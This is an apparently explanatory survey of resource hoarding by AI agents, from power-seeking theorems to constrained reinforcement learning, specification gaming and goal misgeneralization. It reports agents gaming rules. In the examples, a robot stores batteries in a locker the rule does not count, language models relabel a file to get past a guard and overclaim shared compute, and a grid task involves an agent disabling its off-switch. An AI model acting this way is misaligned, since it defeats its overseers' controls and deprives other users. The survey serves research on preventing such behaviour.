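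The depot robot has nothing like the other concerns Thorstad describes. Its reward counts only deliveries, so anything that raises the expected number of deliveries is worth taking. If the designers subtracted 0.5 from its reward for each battery beyond the fifth, it would do best to stop at five, even though the spares would be just as useful for late parcels. To predict whether an agent will hoard a useful resource, we therefore need to know what else affects its reward.

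Thorstad makes three objections to the theorems themselves, mainly those of Turner and colleagues. First, the theorems are about preserving options and avoiding shutdown, and little argument connects these to accumulating resources. Second, an agent can keep its options open without taking as much as possible. Third, having POWER only means being well placed to achieve goals, and those goals could include helping people or saving whales.

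He also objects that the results depend on how a modeller divides the world into states. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states. The agent can never leave it and does nothing there but count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most rearrangements of reward favour going there. If agents would go there, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. If they would not, because the Dreamland states are all much the same to them, the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour.

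A similar change to the depot would reverse the earlier count. Suppose a robot without a battery can choose among 50 numbered parking bays when the shelf locks, and can then stay there forever. With "holding" and "delivered", there are now 52 final states, and a bay has the highest reward in 50 out of every 52 rearrangements. Most rearrangements therefore favour leaving the battery on the shelf. The real reward has not changed, and the robot still does best to take batteries for late parcels.

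Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, regardless of what it would do if they were rearranged. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone could in principle have those two values swapped, but that does not mean Thorstad came close to having them that way himself. Rearranged values help predict an agent's behaviour only if its training could easily have produced them.

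Turner and colleagues reply in part that designers who aim for a good reward may still find it hard to specify one that creates no harmful incentive. Krakovna and Kramar go further by excluding goals that do not fit the agent's training, but they treat the remaining goals as equally likely, so Thorstad's objection applies to that step too. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) makes an informal case that does not depend on counting. Power is useful for pursuing objectives, so systems that plan in pursuit of problematic objectives will by default have incentives to seek it. This argument assumes that AI systems plan and have problematic objectives, but not that they share human drives.

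Thorstad also doubts that capable systems would make simple mistakes about means and ends. He asked GPT-4o, an older language model, whether it would collect keys without opening chests in a game that rewards opened chests. It answered that "hoarding keys without using them would be counterproductive". This shows that the model could describe a sensible strategy, but it is weak evidence about what the model would do after reinforcement learning in such a game.

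In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) responds to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper and to other sceptics by asking how much of the claim can still be defended. He considers agents that maximise expected utility in a decision tree, where choices and chance events lead to a final outcome. To represent ignorance of an agent's goals, he treats its utility function as random, with no outcome favoured in advance. A convergent instrumental goal is then one that is rational to pursue under most such utility functions.

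In this framework, if one option keeps open everything a second option does and more, it is at least as good under every utility function, because the agent need not use the extra possibilities. A robot that can take three spare batteries without giving anything up, and can leave them unused, loses nothing by taking them. The comparison is harder if the robot must choose between three batteries and a pass to another storeroom, since each allows something the other does not. Tarsney proves that neither power nor any other convergent goal can rank every set of options an agent might face. Without knowing the robot's goals, it may be impossible to predict its choice.

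He concludes that the claim that power is a convergent goal has some truth but may have little predictive value. The claim is more useful for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, because an agent that can bring about almost any outcome has little to gain from an alternative. Most hoarding offers nothing close to that much power. Taking a battery usually uses time or energy that the agent could have used for something else, so more batteries don't automatically mean more options.

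### When running out ends the run

An agent may also need a reserve to keep operating. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop, Lee, Farmer and others, 2025), mentioned earlier, studies agents that must stop when a budget reaches zero. Rewards add to the budget and losses reduce it. The agent tries to maximise its total reward over a fixed number of steps, and this objective includes no explicit preference for caution or risk.

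The main example is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction. If the budget falls to zero, the user ends the conversation. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer or give a very detailed one. The last column of the table shows the expected reward from the assistant's point of view when its budget is 10 and only one round is left.

| Response | Possible rewards | Expected reward | Expected reward with a budget of 10 |
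|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer is best on average, but the assistant chooses the very detailed one. With a budget of 10, it can lose only 10, so a loss of 100 is no worse for it than a loss of 20. Jarne Ornia and colleagues compare this to limited liability, the rule that protects a company's shareholders from its remaining debts. The user, however, may bear the full loss. Given the figures in the table, the very detailed answer is the assistant's best choice in the last round at any budget below 50.

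With many rounds to go, losing the whole budget also means losing all future rewards. An assistant with a small budget therefore does better to keep asking for more detail, which earns little but carries no risk, until it has built up a reserve. Once its budget is large enough, it gives the moderate answer, because a single bad result will not end the conversation. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove more generally that agents with low budgets are cautious when the horizon is long and take risks when it is short, while agents with large budgets choose the action with the highest expected reward.

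Whether an agent saves a resource depends on its planning horizon as well as on scarcity. A depot robot that ran on its own batteries might guard them early in a long shift and risk the last one near the end. The horizon can also create a conflict between an agent and the person it works for. If designers tell an AI assistant to plan for one conversation while the user cares about the next ten, it may take risks that the user would not accept.

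Larger penalties may not help, because raising the worst loss from 100 to 1,000 makes no difference to an assistant that can lose only 10. Jarne Ornia and colleagues suggest increasing the reward for a safer action instead, but this guarantees that the agent avoids the bad outcome only if some action cannot lead to it. Their model has a single resource, and the agent knows all the odds and plans perfectly. The reserve consists of rewards the agent has already earned, so the model does not show an agent taking more of a separate resource than its task requires. The closest example is the cautious assistant, which gives up expected reward to protect its reserve. A user who needs a long conversation may welcome this caution, but a user who wants a good answer now is asked for more detail instead.

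### Goods for trade and goods kept from a rival

A surplus can be useful because an agent can trade it. In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022) trained agents in Fruit Market, a simulated world where agents can grow, exchange and eat apples and bananas. In each episode, half the agents are better at producing apples but get more reward from eating bananas, and the reverse is true for the other half. Agents can offer trades to others nearby, such as a certain number of apples for a certain number of bananas.

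The researchers trained a population of 16 agents, ten of which took part in each episode. Each agent had its own neural network and learned only from its own experience, for about 800 million steps on average. Nobody programmed them to trade. At first, the agents slowly produced the fruit they preferred to eat. Later they learned to specialise in the fruit they were good at producing and exchange it for the other kind.

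An apple farmer produces more apples than it eats and trades the surplus for bananas, which benefits both sides. Producing that surplus is therefore part of doing the task well, though an observer who looked only at the farmer's inventory might think it was hoarding apples. The surplus also becomes more valuable once other agents have learned to trade, although the reward for eating fruit stays the same.

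In some versions of Fruit Market, prices differed between regions, and some agents became merchants, buying fruit where it was cheap and carrying it to where it was expensive. Johanson and colleagues explain that agents could become merchants only after others had learned to trade in a way that created the price difference. A merchant's stock is a sensible reserve as long as the merchant can expect to sell it. If the price difference disappeared and the merchant kept buying, the stock would begin to look like hoarding.

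An agent can also benefit from holding a resource because a rival has to go without it. Suppose the depot's designers set up a contest in which each robot gains 1 point for every delivery it makes and loses 1 for every delivery by its rival. One robot has made its five deliveries, three batteries remain on the shelf, and the rival needs them for its last three parcels. By taking all three, the first robot avoids losing 3 points, even though it will never use the batteries. This is good play if the designers only want to find out which robot can win, but if they introduced the contest to get more parcels delivered, the robot is hoarding and keeps three parcels from leaving the depot.

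## Constraints that are missing, too weak or set on the wrong quantity

The depot robot with late parcels empties the shelf because nothing in its training penalizes it for what the other robots lose. Its reward for deliveries may be what the designers want. They can keep that reward and add a separate constraint on how much the robot may take. Whether the robot then hoards depends on how strict the constraint is and which quantity it limits.

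### Maximising reward within a limit

The standard mathematical form for such problems is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds one or more limits to the loop of states, actions and rewards. Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, treats a single controller that minimises one cost while keeping others within stated bounds. In reinforcement learning the problem usually reads

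maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here J_R(π) is the expected return of the policy π. The environment also supplies a second number at each step, the cost. J_C(π) is the expected total cost, and d is the limit on it. If the cost in the depot is 1 for each battery the robot takes beyond the fifth, J_C(π) is the expected number of excess batteries per shift, and d = 0 forbids any excess.

Many algorithms combine the two totals into one quantity, the Lagrangian:

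J_R − λ(J_C − d)

The multiplier λ is zero or more and sets the penalty per unit of cost. Suppose again that three late parcels arrive together with probability p. Each excess battery then adds p to the expected return and λ to the penalty, so the robot does best to take all three spares if λ is below p and none if λ is above p.

Designers can fix the multiplier λ in advance. The term λd is then the same for every policy, so the limit d no longer affects which policy is best, and the constraint's effect depends on λ alone. A value that works well in one task may be useless in another. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes tests of eight fixed multipliers, from 0.3 to 1,000, in five simulated tasks. The largest multiplier up to which agents kept more than 75 percent of their unpenalised return was 1 in one task, 10 in two and 30 in the other two.

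The alternative is to learn λ during training, raising it when the cost exceeds the limit and lowering it when the cost falls below:

λ ← max(0, λ + β(J_C − d))

where β is a step size. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Situational-Constrained Sequential Resources Allocation via Reinforcement Learning*, use an update of this form for distributing medical supplies and pesticide, and subtract the resulting penalty from the reward.

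Suppose p = 0.1, β = 0.03 and d = 0, and the robot finds its best policy after every change in λ. At λ = 0 it takes three excess batteries, so λ rises to 0.09. That is still below 0.1, so the robot takes three again and λ rises to 0.18. The robot then takes none, and λ stays at 0.18.

With d = 1, the multiplier never settles. It reaches 0.12 after two rounds, then cycles through 0.09, 0.15 and 0.12. The robot takes three excess batteries whenever the multiplier is 0.09 and none in the other two rounds of each cycle. Real policies change more gradually, but oscillation is a known problem with learned multipliers. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats training as a control loop and damps the oscillation with a controller that estimates disturbances.

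Prices and limits are closely related in theory. Altman's *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (1998) showed that under suitable conditions a linear program for the constrained problem has the same optimal value as its dual, in which the constraints have prices. In the depot with d = 1 and p = 0.1, the best return within the limit and the best value of the Lagrangian at λ = 0.1 are both 5.1. But at that price the robot does equally well with no spares or three, so the price alone does not determine how many it takes.

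A hard limit works without a penalty for taking more. In action masking, the designers remove a forbidden action from the agent's list of choices. If the mask limits a depot robot to five batteries, the robot can still deliver or wait after taking the fifth, but it cannot take a sixth, however likely late parcels are. This is a disadvantage when p is above one half, because the designers would then want the robot to take the spares.

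### Four faults in the depot

The simplest fault is to have no constraint at all, which is why the robot with late parcels takes all eight batteries.

A penalty can also be too small. The table shows how much taking the three spares changes the robot's expected return, for several penalties per excess battery. A positive number means the penalty is too small to outweigh the benefit of taking them.

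| Penalty per excess battery | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.30 | +0.90 | +1.80 |
| 0.05 | +0.15 | +0.75 | +1.65 |
| 0.2 | −0.30 | +0.30 | +1.20 |
| 0.5 | −1.20 | −0.60 | +0.30 |

A penalty of 0.05 reduces the gain from hoarding without removing it. A penalty of 0.2 prevents hoarding at p = 0.1, and designers who tested the robot only under those conditions would think they had solved the problem. If late parcels became more common and p rose to 0.3, a robot that kept learning would start to hoard, even though nobody had changed the reward or the penalty. Only the penalty of 0.5, which equals the others' loss, makes the robot take spares exactly when its gain exceeds that loss. At p = 0.6 it takes all three, which is no longer hoarding because the robot gains more from them than the others lose.

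If the multiplier is learned, the designers don't have to guess its value, but they still have to know the right limit. With d = 0, the multiplier rises until it exceeds p, even if p is 0.6 and the spares are worth taking. Zhang and colleagues allow limits that depend on circumstances, such as a rule that if one region receives more than a certain amount, another must receive at least a minimum. A similar rule for the depot could require three batteries on the shelf only on days when late parcels are unlikely.

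A constraint can also fail because it limits only an average. If the robot may take an average of one excess battery per shift, it can take one every shift, or three every third shift and none in the others. If each late parcel earns 1, the two policies have the same expected return. If customers pay only for a complete late order of three, taking one spare per shift earns nothing extra, while taking three in a third of the shifts raises the average return from 5 to 5.1, so the robot has an incentive to clear the shelf occasionally. With the diminishing chances used earlier (0.6 for the first spare, 0.3 for the second and 0.1 for the third), taking one spare per shift would earn more, at 0.6 per shift compared with about 0.33.

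For the other robots, the difference between the policies depends on how their losses add up. If they lose 0.5 for each missing battery, their average loss is the same under both policies. But if an empty shelf stops their work, three missing batteries at once could do far more damage than one missing battery on three separate days.

Designers can tighten the constraint by applying it in every state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the single multiplier with a neural network that outputs one for each state. If the expected future cost could never exceed 1 from any state, the robot could not take three spares in a row, because after the first, the two still to come would put the expected cost above 1. The paper also notes that using a network for the multipliers worsens the oscillations in training.

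The last fault is to limit the wrong quantity. Suppose the designers forbid the robot to carry more than one battery at a time, since one is enough for any delivery. The robot can put a battery in a locker beside the shelf without using an extra step. Five times, it takes a battery and makes a delivery. It then takes the last three batteries one at a time, putting the first two in the locker and keeping the third in hand. The robot has emptied the shelf without breaking the rule, because the rule doesn't count batteries in the locker.

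Making this rule stricter wouldn't help, because the robot never breaks it. A cap of five batteries in hand would fail even without a locker, since a robot that finishes its deliveries first never holds more than three. A rule that three batteries must stay on the shelf would work better, because the designers care about how many are left there.

### A harvest that costs others

In the common-pool study by Perolat and colleagues, 12 agents harvested apples in a simulated orchard. Each agent earned reward only for the apples it collected and received no penalty for harming the other agents. Apples grew back faster where more apples remained nearby. With more than four inside a small radius, the chance of regrowth at an empty spot was 10 percent per step. It was 5 percent with three or four, 1 percent with one or two, and zero with none. So once the agents had picked a patch bare, it stayed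 bare for the rest of the 1,000-step episode.

Suppose that picking an apple now means three fewer apples later, and that the 12 agents would have shared those three equally. The agent that picks it gains one apple and loses only a quarter of one. An agent alone in the orchard would lose all three, so it would do better to wait. When Perolat and colleagues trained a single agent on a small map, it learned to harvest sustainably.

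The group learned differently. Each agent could fire a beam that removed another agent from the game for 25 steps. A hit gave neither agent a direct reward or penalty, but the removed agent could not collect apples and the agent that fired lost a little time.

Perolat and colleagues describe three phases. In the first, which they call naïvety, the agents wandered almost at random, and enough apples remained for the orchard to recover. After about 900 episodes, they had become so good at finding apples that they stripped the orchard, often by the middle of an episode. At the low point of this "tragedy" phase, they collected less than half as many apples as they had at the start of training.

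After about 1,500 episodes the harvest began to recover. Agents had learned to remove rivals with the beam, at first when apples were scarce and later even when they were plentiful. With fewer agents harvesting, more apples survived to regrow. The total harvest eventually rose slightly above its original level, although conflict kept increasing. With the beam disabled, agents learned much less sustainable policies.

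An agent's own return is a poor measure of how the group is doing, so the researchers used four other measures. *Efficiency* is the total reward the group collects per step. *Equality* is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality. *Sustainability* is the average step at which agents collect apples. It is about 250 if they strip the orchard at a steady pace by step 500, and about 500 if they harvest evenly throughout. *Peace* is the average number of agents that are not in time-out.

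In one experiment, only one of the 12 agents could use the beam. That agent drove the others out of a small territory, kept the apples there healthy and collected more apples than they did. The others usually exhausted the rest of the map. When all the agents could use the beam, maps with walled areas and single entrances produced more inequality than open ones, because agents could keep rivals out more easily. On one map where the areas were not equally productive, the first agent to take control of an area kept its advantage.

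This conflict left the group worse off than it could have been. Late in training, an agent did better with a policy that used the beam than with one that didn't, whatever the others did. If all 12 agents followed that incentive, they would all use the beam, but the average return was highest when only five did.

Over-harvesting here resembles hoarding in a depot with no penalty, except that the agents consume the apples instead of storing them. The agent with a territory comes closer to hoarding, since it keeps a living stock away from its rivals. But the experimenters deliberately chose self-interested rewards to model how people use fisheries and pastures, so the rewards matched what they intended. The harvest is excessive only by the standard of what is best for the whole group. The agents had no means of bargaining or agreeing on rules, so trial and error was enough to produce both the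 depletion and the territories.

### Caps on what language models request

*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested limits on language models' use of a shared resource. In each episode, four agents shared 100 units of computing capacity. Each agent saw the needs and values of all four tasks and made one request. If the requests totaled more than 100 units, the system divided the capacity in proportion to them.

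A rule that divides a resource in proportion to requests rewards exaggeration. Suppose four agents share 100 units and their tasks need 20, 25, 25 and 30. If the first agent asks for 60 and the others ask for what they need, the first receives about 43, more than twice what it can use, and the others receive about 18, 18 and 21. If the system caps each request at 30, the first agent receives about 27 and the others about 23, 23 and 27. The cap reduces the harm but doesn't prevent it, because 30 is still more than the first agent needs.

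The researchers told the agents to maximise either the payoff of the person or organisation they represented or total welfare. One model, GPT-4.1 Mini, claimed no more than it needed under the self-interested instruction without a cap, but it overclaimed substantially when told to maximise total welfare. The table gives its average results under the welfare instruction, where an overclaim ratio of 0 means no excess.

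| Rule | Overclaim ratio | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Cap of 30, number hidden | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| Cap of 30, number visible | 0.07 | 0.90 |
| Visible cap and an instruction to request only what the task needs | 0 | 0.93 |
| Congestion pricing (a charge for adding to demand) | 0.04 | 0.97 |

Some of the agents' written explanations suggest why a well-intentioned instruction led to worse results. Agents argued that aiming for total welfare justified requesting enough for the wider system, even when this was more than their own task needed. When several agents did so independently, the proportional rule wasted capacity. The agents applied the objective to the wrong quantity, much as the depot designers applied their cap to the wrong count of batteries.

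Abdullah X found this pattern after the main analysis and calls the comparisons between rules descriptive and post hoc. They come from one model and 24 sets of task needs, so they justify a new experiment but do not reliably rank the rules. The model also received the instruction in a prompt and was not trained on rewards from this task, so the result does not show what reinforcement learning under the same rules would produce.

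The study gives firmer evidence on whether showing agents the cap changes what they request, a narrower question that the researchers had specified in advance. A few agents treated the cap as a target when they were shown it. Among all the models' decisions where the task needed less than 30 units, requests for exactly 30 rose from 0 to 7 out of 256 under self-interest, and from 2 to 16 under total welfare. Adding the instruction to request only what was needed brought both counts back to zero.

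### A penalty tested in a cleaning task

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) tested whether a penalty could repair a faulty reward. A robot moves on a grid of 25 cells, four of which contain dirt. It can carry one unit of dirt to a bin, or it can cover dirt with a rug. A sensor counts both empty and covered cells as clean. The true objective is the number of units the robot puts in the bin, which is not part of the training reward.

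A robot trained on the sensor reward alone delivered nothing and covered two cells. Osei then added a penalty of 1 each time the robot covered a cell and a penalty of 1 if it still held dirt at the end, both multiplied by a fixed λ of 2. Covering a cell now gained the robot 1 from the sensor but lost it 2, which reduced its total reward. The retrained robot covered nothing and delivered two of the four units.

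Besides having the penalty, the second robot trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of a robot delivering dirt to the bin. Osei explains that a robot exploring at random can easily discover covering but is unlikely to complete a whole delivery. The demonstrations were important to the gain. In an earlier version, ordinary experience gradually overwrote them in memory, and performance on the true objective fell back toward the first robot's.

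Longer training alone is a less likely explanation, since the first robot showed no upward trend over its 500 episodes and had no incentive to prefer delivery. But Osei reports no run trained from the start with only the penalty, and none with only demonstrations. A fair comparison would train robots with the penalty, demonstrations, both or neither, for the same number of episodes and on several layouts. The published result shows that the combination can help on one layout, but not how much of the gain is due to the penalty.

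The second robot also ended its run holding a unit of dirt. Osei says the final policy does not do this, but the logged cost was 1 and there were no coverings, which leaves only undelivered dirt. One possible reason is that the robot's input did not include the current step number, so it could not directly anticipate the penalty at the end. Discounting also weakened the penalty. At Osei's γ of 0.95, a penalty of 2 that is 14 steps away counts for slightly less than the 1 gained from a pick-up.

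Osei proves that in this grid the sensor's total gain always equals the true total plus the total cost. If a hard limit kept the cost at or below K, the true total would be at least the sensor's gain minus K in every episode, not just on average. Osei did not test such a limit, which would be harder to enforce than a ban on covering because the system would have to stop the robot from picking up dirt it had no time to deliver. A robot that did nothing would also satisfy the guarantee, since its true total and its sensor's gain would both be zero.

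### Penalising changes in what the agent could do

All these constraints require designers to know in advance what to limit. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposes a penalty for cases where designers do not know this. The penalty discourages an agent from greatly changing its ability to achieve goals, including goals it does not have.

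The method uses a set of auxiliary rewards, which can be random. For each auxiliary reward i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the best return the agent could get under that reward after taking action a in state s. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. The agent trains on

R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The numerator adds up how much the action changes the agent's prospects under each auxiliary reward, compared with doing nothing. Dividing by the total prospects keeps the penalty on a similar scale in different situations.

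Suppose the depot robot has one last chance to take a spare battery before the shelf locks, and must then stay either empty-handed or holding the battery. Each auxiliary reward gives these two states random values between 0 and 1. The two values differ by 1/3 on average, and doing nothing has an average value of 1/2, so with many auxiliary rewards the fraction is about 2/3. At λ = 0.67, Turner and colleagues' default, the penalty for taking the battery is about 0.45. Including the small chance of delivering the late parcel barely changes this figure. The penalty is well above the 0.1 the robot expects from a late parcel, so the robot would leave the battery on the shelf. The designers did not have to specify anything about other robots or how many batteries to leave.

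The penalty counts increases in ability as well as decreases. Counting increases is essential for preventing hoarding, since a stockpile usually increases what an agent can do. Turner and colleagues chose this design with shutdown in mind, because an agent that disables its off-switch keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, and a penalty on decreases alone would not discourage that.

They tested the method in five small grid tasks. In four of them, an agent had to reach a goal without pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch or blocking a moving pallet. In the fifth, it had to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and not put it back. An ordinary agent failed three of the five tasks. The full method, which planned several steps ahead, passed all of them. A version that penalised only decreases failed the off-switch test, as expected. None of the tasks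 involved collecting a resource, so they support using the method against hoarding only indirectly.

The result still depends on λ. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished an episode by reaching its goal, because doing so removed all its other prospects and the penalty for that exceeded the reward of 1. In the depot, a similar penalty could also apply to the five batteries the robot needs. Designers would have to find a value of λ that discourages surplus pick-ups but still lets the robot do its work.

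The method also measures only one agent's abilities. Suppose only one robot can open a certain locker, and it moves three batteries there from the shelf while the shelf is still open. That robot can fetch the batteries from either place, so its own abilities hardly change and the penalty is small, even though the other robots can no longer get any of the three.

Later work made the method more practical. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied it to larger, randomly generated worlds and found that a single random auxiliary reward was enough to avoid many side effects. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ while the agent operates, which guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Such a limit can still allow several bad outcomes close together, as the depot's average limit did.

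### Does every limit have a price?

Sarma (2026) argues in *Agency and Architectural Limits* that choosing better numbers would not fix weak penalties, because systems built on optimisation, particularly language models trained on human feedback, must combine everything they value into a single score. Enough reward can therefore outweigh any norm. If accuracy counts for 100 points and pleasing the user can bring 101, the system gives up accuracy. Sarma concludes that such systems can never treat an act as forbidden outright, and so can never be governed by norms.

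The depot robot with a penalty of 0.2 behaves just as Sarma describes, leaving the spares at p = 0.1 and taking them at p = 0.3. But a penalty can be large enough that taking the spares is never worthwhile. A spare battery can add at most 1 to the return, because the most it can do is make the late parcels certain to arrive, so a penalty of 1.01 would stop the robot at every possible p. That penalty would still be a weight, however, and it would no longer stop the robot at every p if the designers later raised the reward for a late parcel to 20.

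Ranking objectives in strict order removes the exchange rate between them. If the robot first minimises the number of excess batteries and only then maximises deliveries, no number of late parcels can make a sixth battery worthwhile. Sarma objects that such rankings have a hidden threshold, the point at which the system stops improving the first objective and turns to the second. This is fair when the first objective could always improve further, as accuracy perhaps could. But the number of excess batteries can't go below zero, so the robot can meet this objective completely before it considers deliveries.

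An action mask is an even clearer counterexample. The robot still maximises its return, but it can choose only from the actions the mask allows, however large the reward for a masked action would be. Sarma accepts that filters and hard limits can block behaviour but calls this "external management, not internal governance". On this view, the need for a mask proves that the optimiser has no boundaries of its own.

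This reply changes the claim to one about where a limit must be located to count as the agent's own. The mask still shows that a trained system need not trade a limit against reward in what it does. Sarma's argument applies to systems in which maximising an objective determines every output, which isn't true of a robot with a mask. Nor is it obvious which locations should count, since a programmer can build the mask into the last layer of the policy's network or put it in a separate program, and the robot will behave identically.

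It is also doubtful that trained language models fit Sarma's description. Training adjusts a model to raise a score, but the finished model produces text from learned probabilities and need not compare the rewards of possible answers. Sarma cites jailbreaks, prompts that lead a model to comply with requests it normally refuses, as evidence that refusals are only weights in a trade-off. Jailbreaks do show that refusals can fail, but a model that misclassified a harmful request as harmless would also comply, without trading anything off.

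One experiment in Abdullah X's study measured what models attempted separately from what the system let them do. A language model handled a restricted file and could get a higher payoff by passing it to an outside specialist, which the rules prohibited without approval. Models attempted prohibited actions in 51 of 384 episodes, but a guard program that checked the file's original permissions let none through. In 44 of those 51 episodes, the model later completed the task in a permitted way.

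Another guard checked only the file's current label. In 96 episodes designed to test this weakness, models could relabel the file to make it look safe to share, and 22 of the episodes ended in violations. This guard was as strict as the first but, like the cap on batteries in hand, it checked the wrong thing.

With a detailed written rule and no guard, models attempted no violations in 384 episodes. This is evidence against the idea that models will always break a rule for a better payoff. But the incentive to break the rule was small, since a model that asked for approval could still earn 9 instead of 10, and larger payoffs might have led to different behaviour.

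A robot also learns different things from masks and penalties. A robot trained with a sufficient penalty tries the sixth battery, loses reward and learns to stop at five. A robot trained with a mask from the beginning never tries the sixth battery, so it doesn't learn how taking it would affect its reward. If the designers later remove the mask, nothing in the robot's past rewards will have taught it to leave the remaining batteries on the shelf.

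## Hoarding that earns the agent nothing

In most cases so far, taking too much either raised an agent's return or left it unchanged. But some agents hoard even though the reward is right and hoarding lowers their return. The best-known example comes from a maze with keys and chests that Langosco and colleagues adapted from an existing video game. An agent adds a key to its inventory by moving onto it. When an agent with a key reaches a chest, the chest opens and the key disappears. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens but none for collecting keys.

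The agent trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so every key could open a chest. It was then tested in mazes with the ratio reversed, where half the keys were useless. It still found its way around, but it routinely went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it even headed for the keys in its own inventory, displayed in the top right corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode trying to collect them instead of opening the remaining chests.

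Langosco and colleagues summarise the agent's behavioural objective as collecting as many keys as possible and sometimes visiting chests. They saw the same behaviour in several training runs with different random starting points. They do not report how often the agent collected surplus keys. Its average return was much lower in the test mazes than in training, but the gap measures hoarding only roughly, because it also depends on how many chests an agent can open in each maze.

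The depot robot makes the same mistake when it takes all eight batteries before its first delivery. At γ = 0.9, the delay lowers its return from about 3.09 to about 1.76, a loss of 43 percent.

Langosco and colleagues used far weaker discounting in the maze, with γ = 0.999. At that value, the same delay would reduce the depot robot's return by only about half a percent. An agent that collects the keys first therefore loses little if it eventually opens every chest, but much more if time runs out before then. If the depot shift ended after ten steps, a robot that emptied the shelf first would deliver two parcels instead of five.

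### Why training leaves the habit in place

The key collector is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues something other than what it was rewarded for in training. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) apply the term only when the agent is capable of the intended task in the new situation but its behaviour there fits a different goal. An agent that gets stuck or moves at random doesn't qualify, because it has only lost its skill. Their definition does not require the agent to represent a goal internally or have a "desire" to pursue it.

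Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to collect keys because keys were a denser signal than opened chests and tracked the reward in training. Chests were so common there that an agent with a key would soon find one, so its return depended mainly on how many keys it found. Picking up a key earned nothing in itself but reliably led to reward, so training strengthened the habit. No training maze had surplus keys that could have weakened it. This account is plausible, but they offer it only as one possible reason.

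A correct reward can fail to distinguish between two habits, as a change to the depot shows. Suppose the designers train the robot in a depot with only three batteries on the shelf and six parcels waiting, then move it to the usual depot, which has eight batteries and five parcels. In both depots, a shift lasts ten steps and each delivery earns an undiscounted reward of 1.

| Rule the robot follows | Return in training (3 batteries, 6 parcels) | Return in use (8 batteries, 5 parcels) |
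|---|---|---|
| Take one battery, deliver one parcel, repeat | 3 | 5 |
| Empty the shelf, then deliver | 3 | 2 |

In training, both rules always lead to the same number of deliveries, so the robot could learn either one. If the numbers differed, the first rule would earn more reward.

Adding a few shifts with plenty of batteries might not be enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* gives a theorem about training situations in which pursuing a proxy goal earns a different return from pursuing the true one. With returns scaled from 0 to 1, suppose these situations make up a share α of training, and training stops once a policy is within ε of the best average return. If α is no larger than ε, some policy that pursues the proxy everywhere is good enough for training to stop. If 2 percent of the robot's training shifts took place in the usual depot, the robot would lose three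 fifths of the possible return in those shifts by emptying the shelf, but only 1.2 percent on average across all shifts.

The theorem shows that such a policy can pass, but not that training will produce it. In CoinRun, another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced this failure. Variety helped less in a maze where the agent had to find cheese. The agent kept heading for the upper right corner until the cheese could appear across quite a large region.

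*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proposes letting an adversary choose the training situations. The adversary picks those where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return, so it would keep sending a shelf-emptying robot to depots with too many batteries. In theory, a policy that does nearly as well as possible against this adversary cannot misgeneralize badly in any situation the adversary could have chosen. In experiments, training methods based on this idea were more robust than ordinary training but still failed in some cases. These methods also need a reward that is correct in the unusual situations.

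The habit an agent learns also depends on its earlier training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then trained many of them again with a different object. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects and scored every object by how strongly that agent favoured it. Scores fitted to part of the data correctly predicted, for about 90 percent of the remaining pairs, which object an agent would reach more often, although the training reward did not require such consistency.

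Brown and Young's agents often kept their preferences from the first stage through the second, even for features that no longer earned reward. When the two goals shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably. Similarly, a depot robot that learned to fetch batteries before it learned to deliver parcels might keep fetching too many batteries. But the agents in the experiment did not accumulate anything, so it supports this only by analogy.

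It is also hard to predict which feature an agent will follow. Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it followed colour and chose the gem 89 percent of the time.

A policy can depart from the value estimates that helped train it. In CoinRun, the learned value function was highest at positions beside the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference. When Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through that wall, it did so all 114 times it got there, leaving the positions with the highest estimated value. An agent might therefore keep collecting a resource after its value function has stopped assigning any value to more of it.

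### Shields with no monsters left

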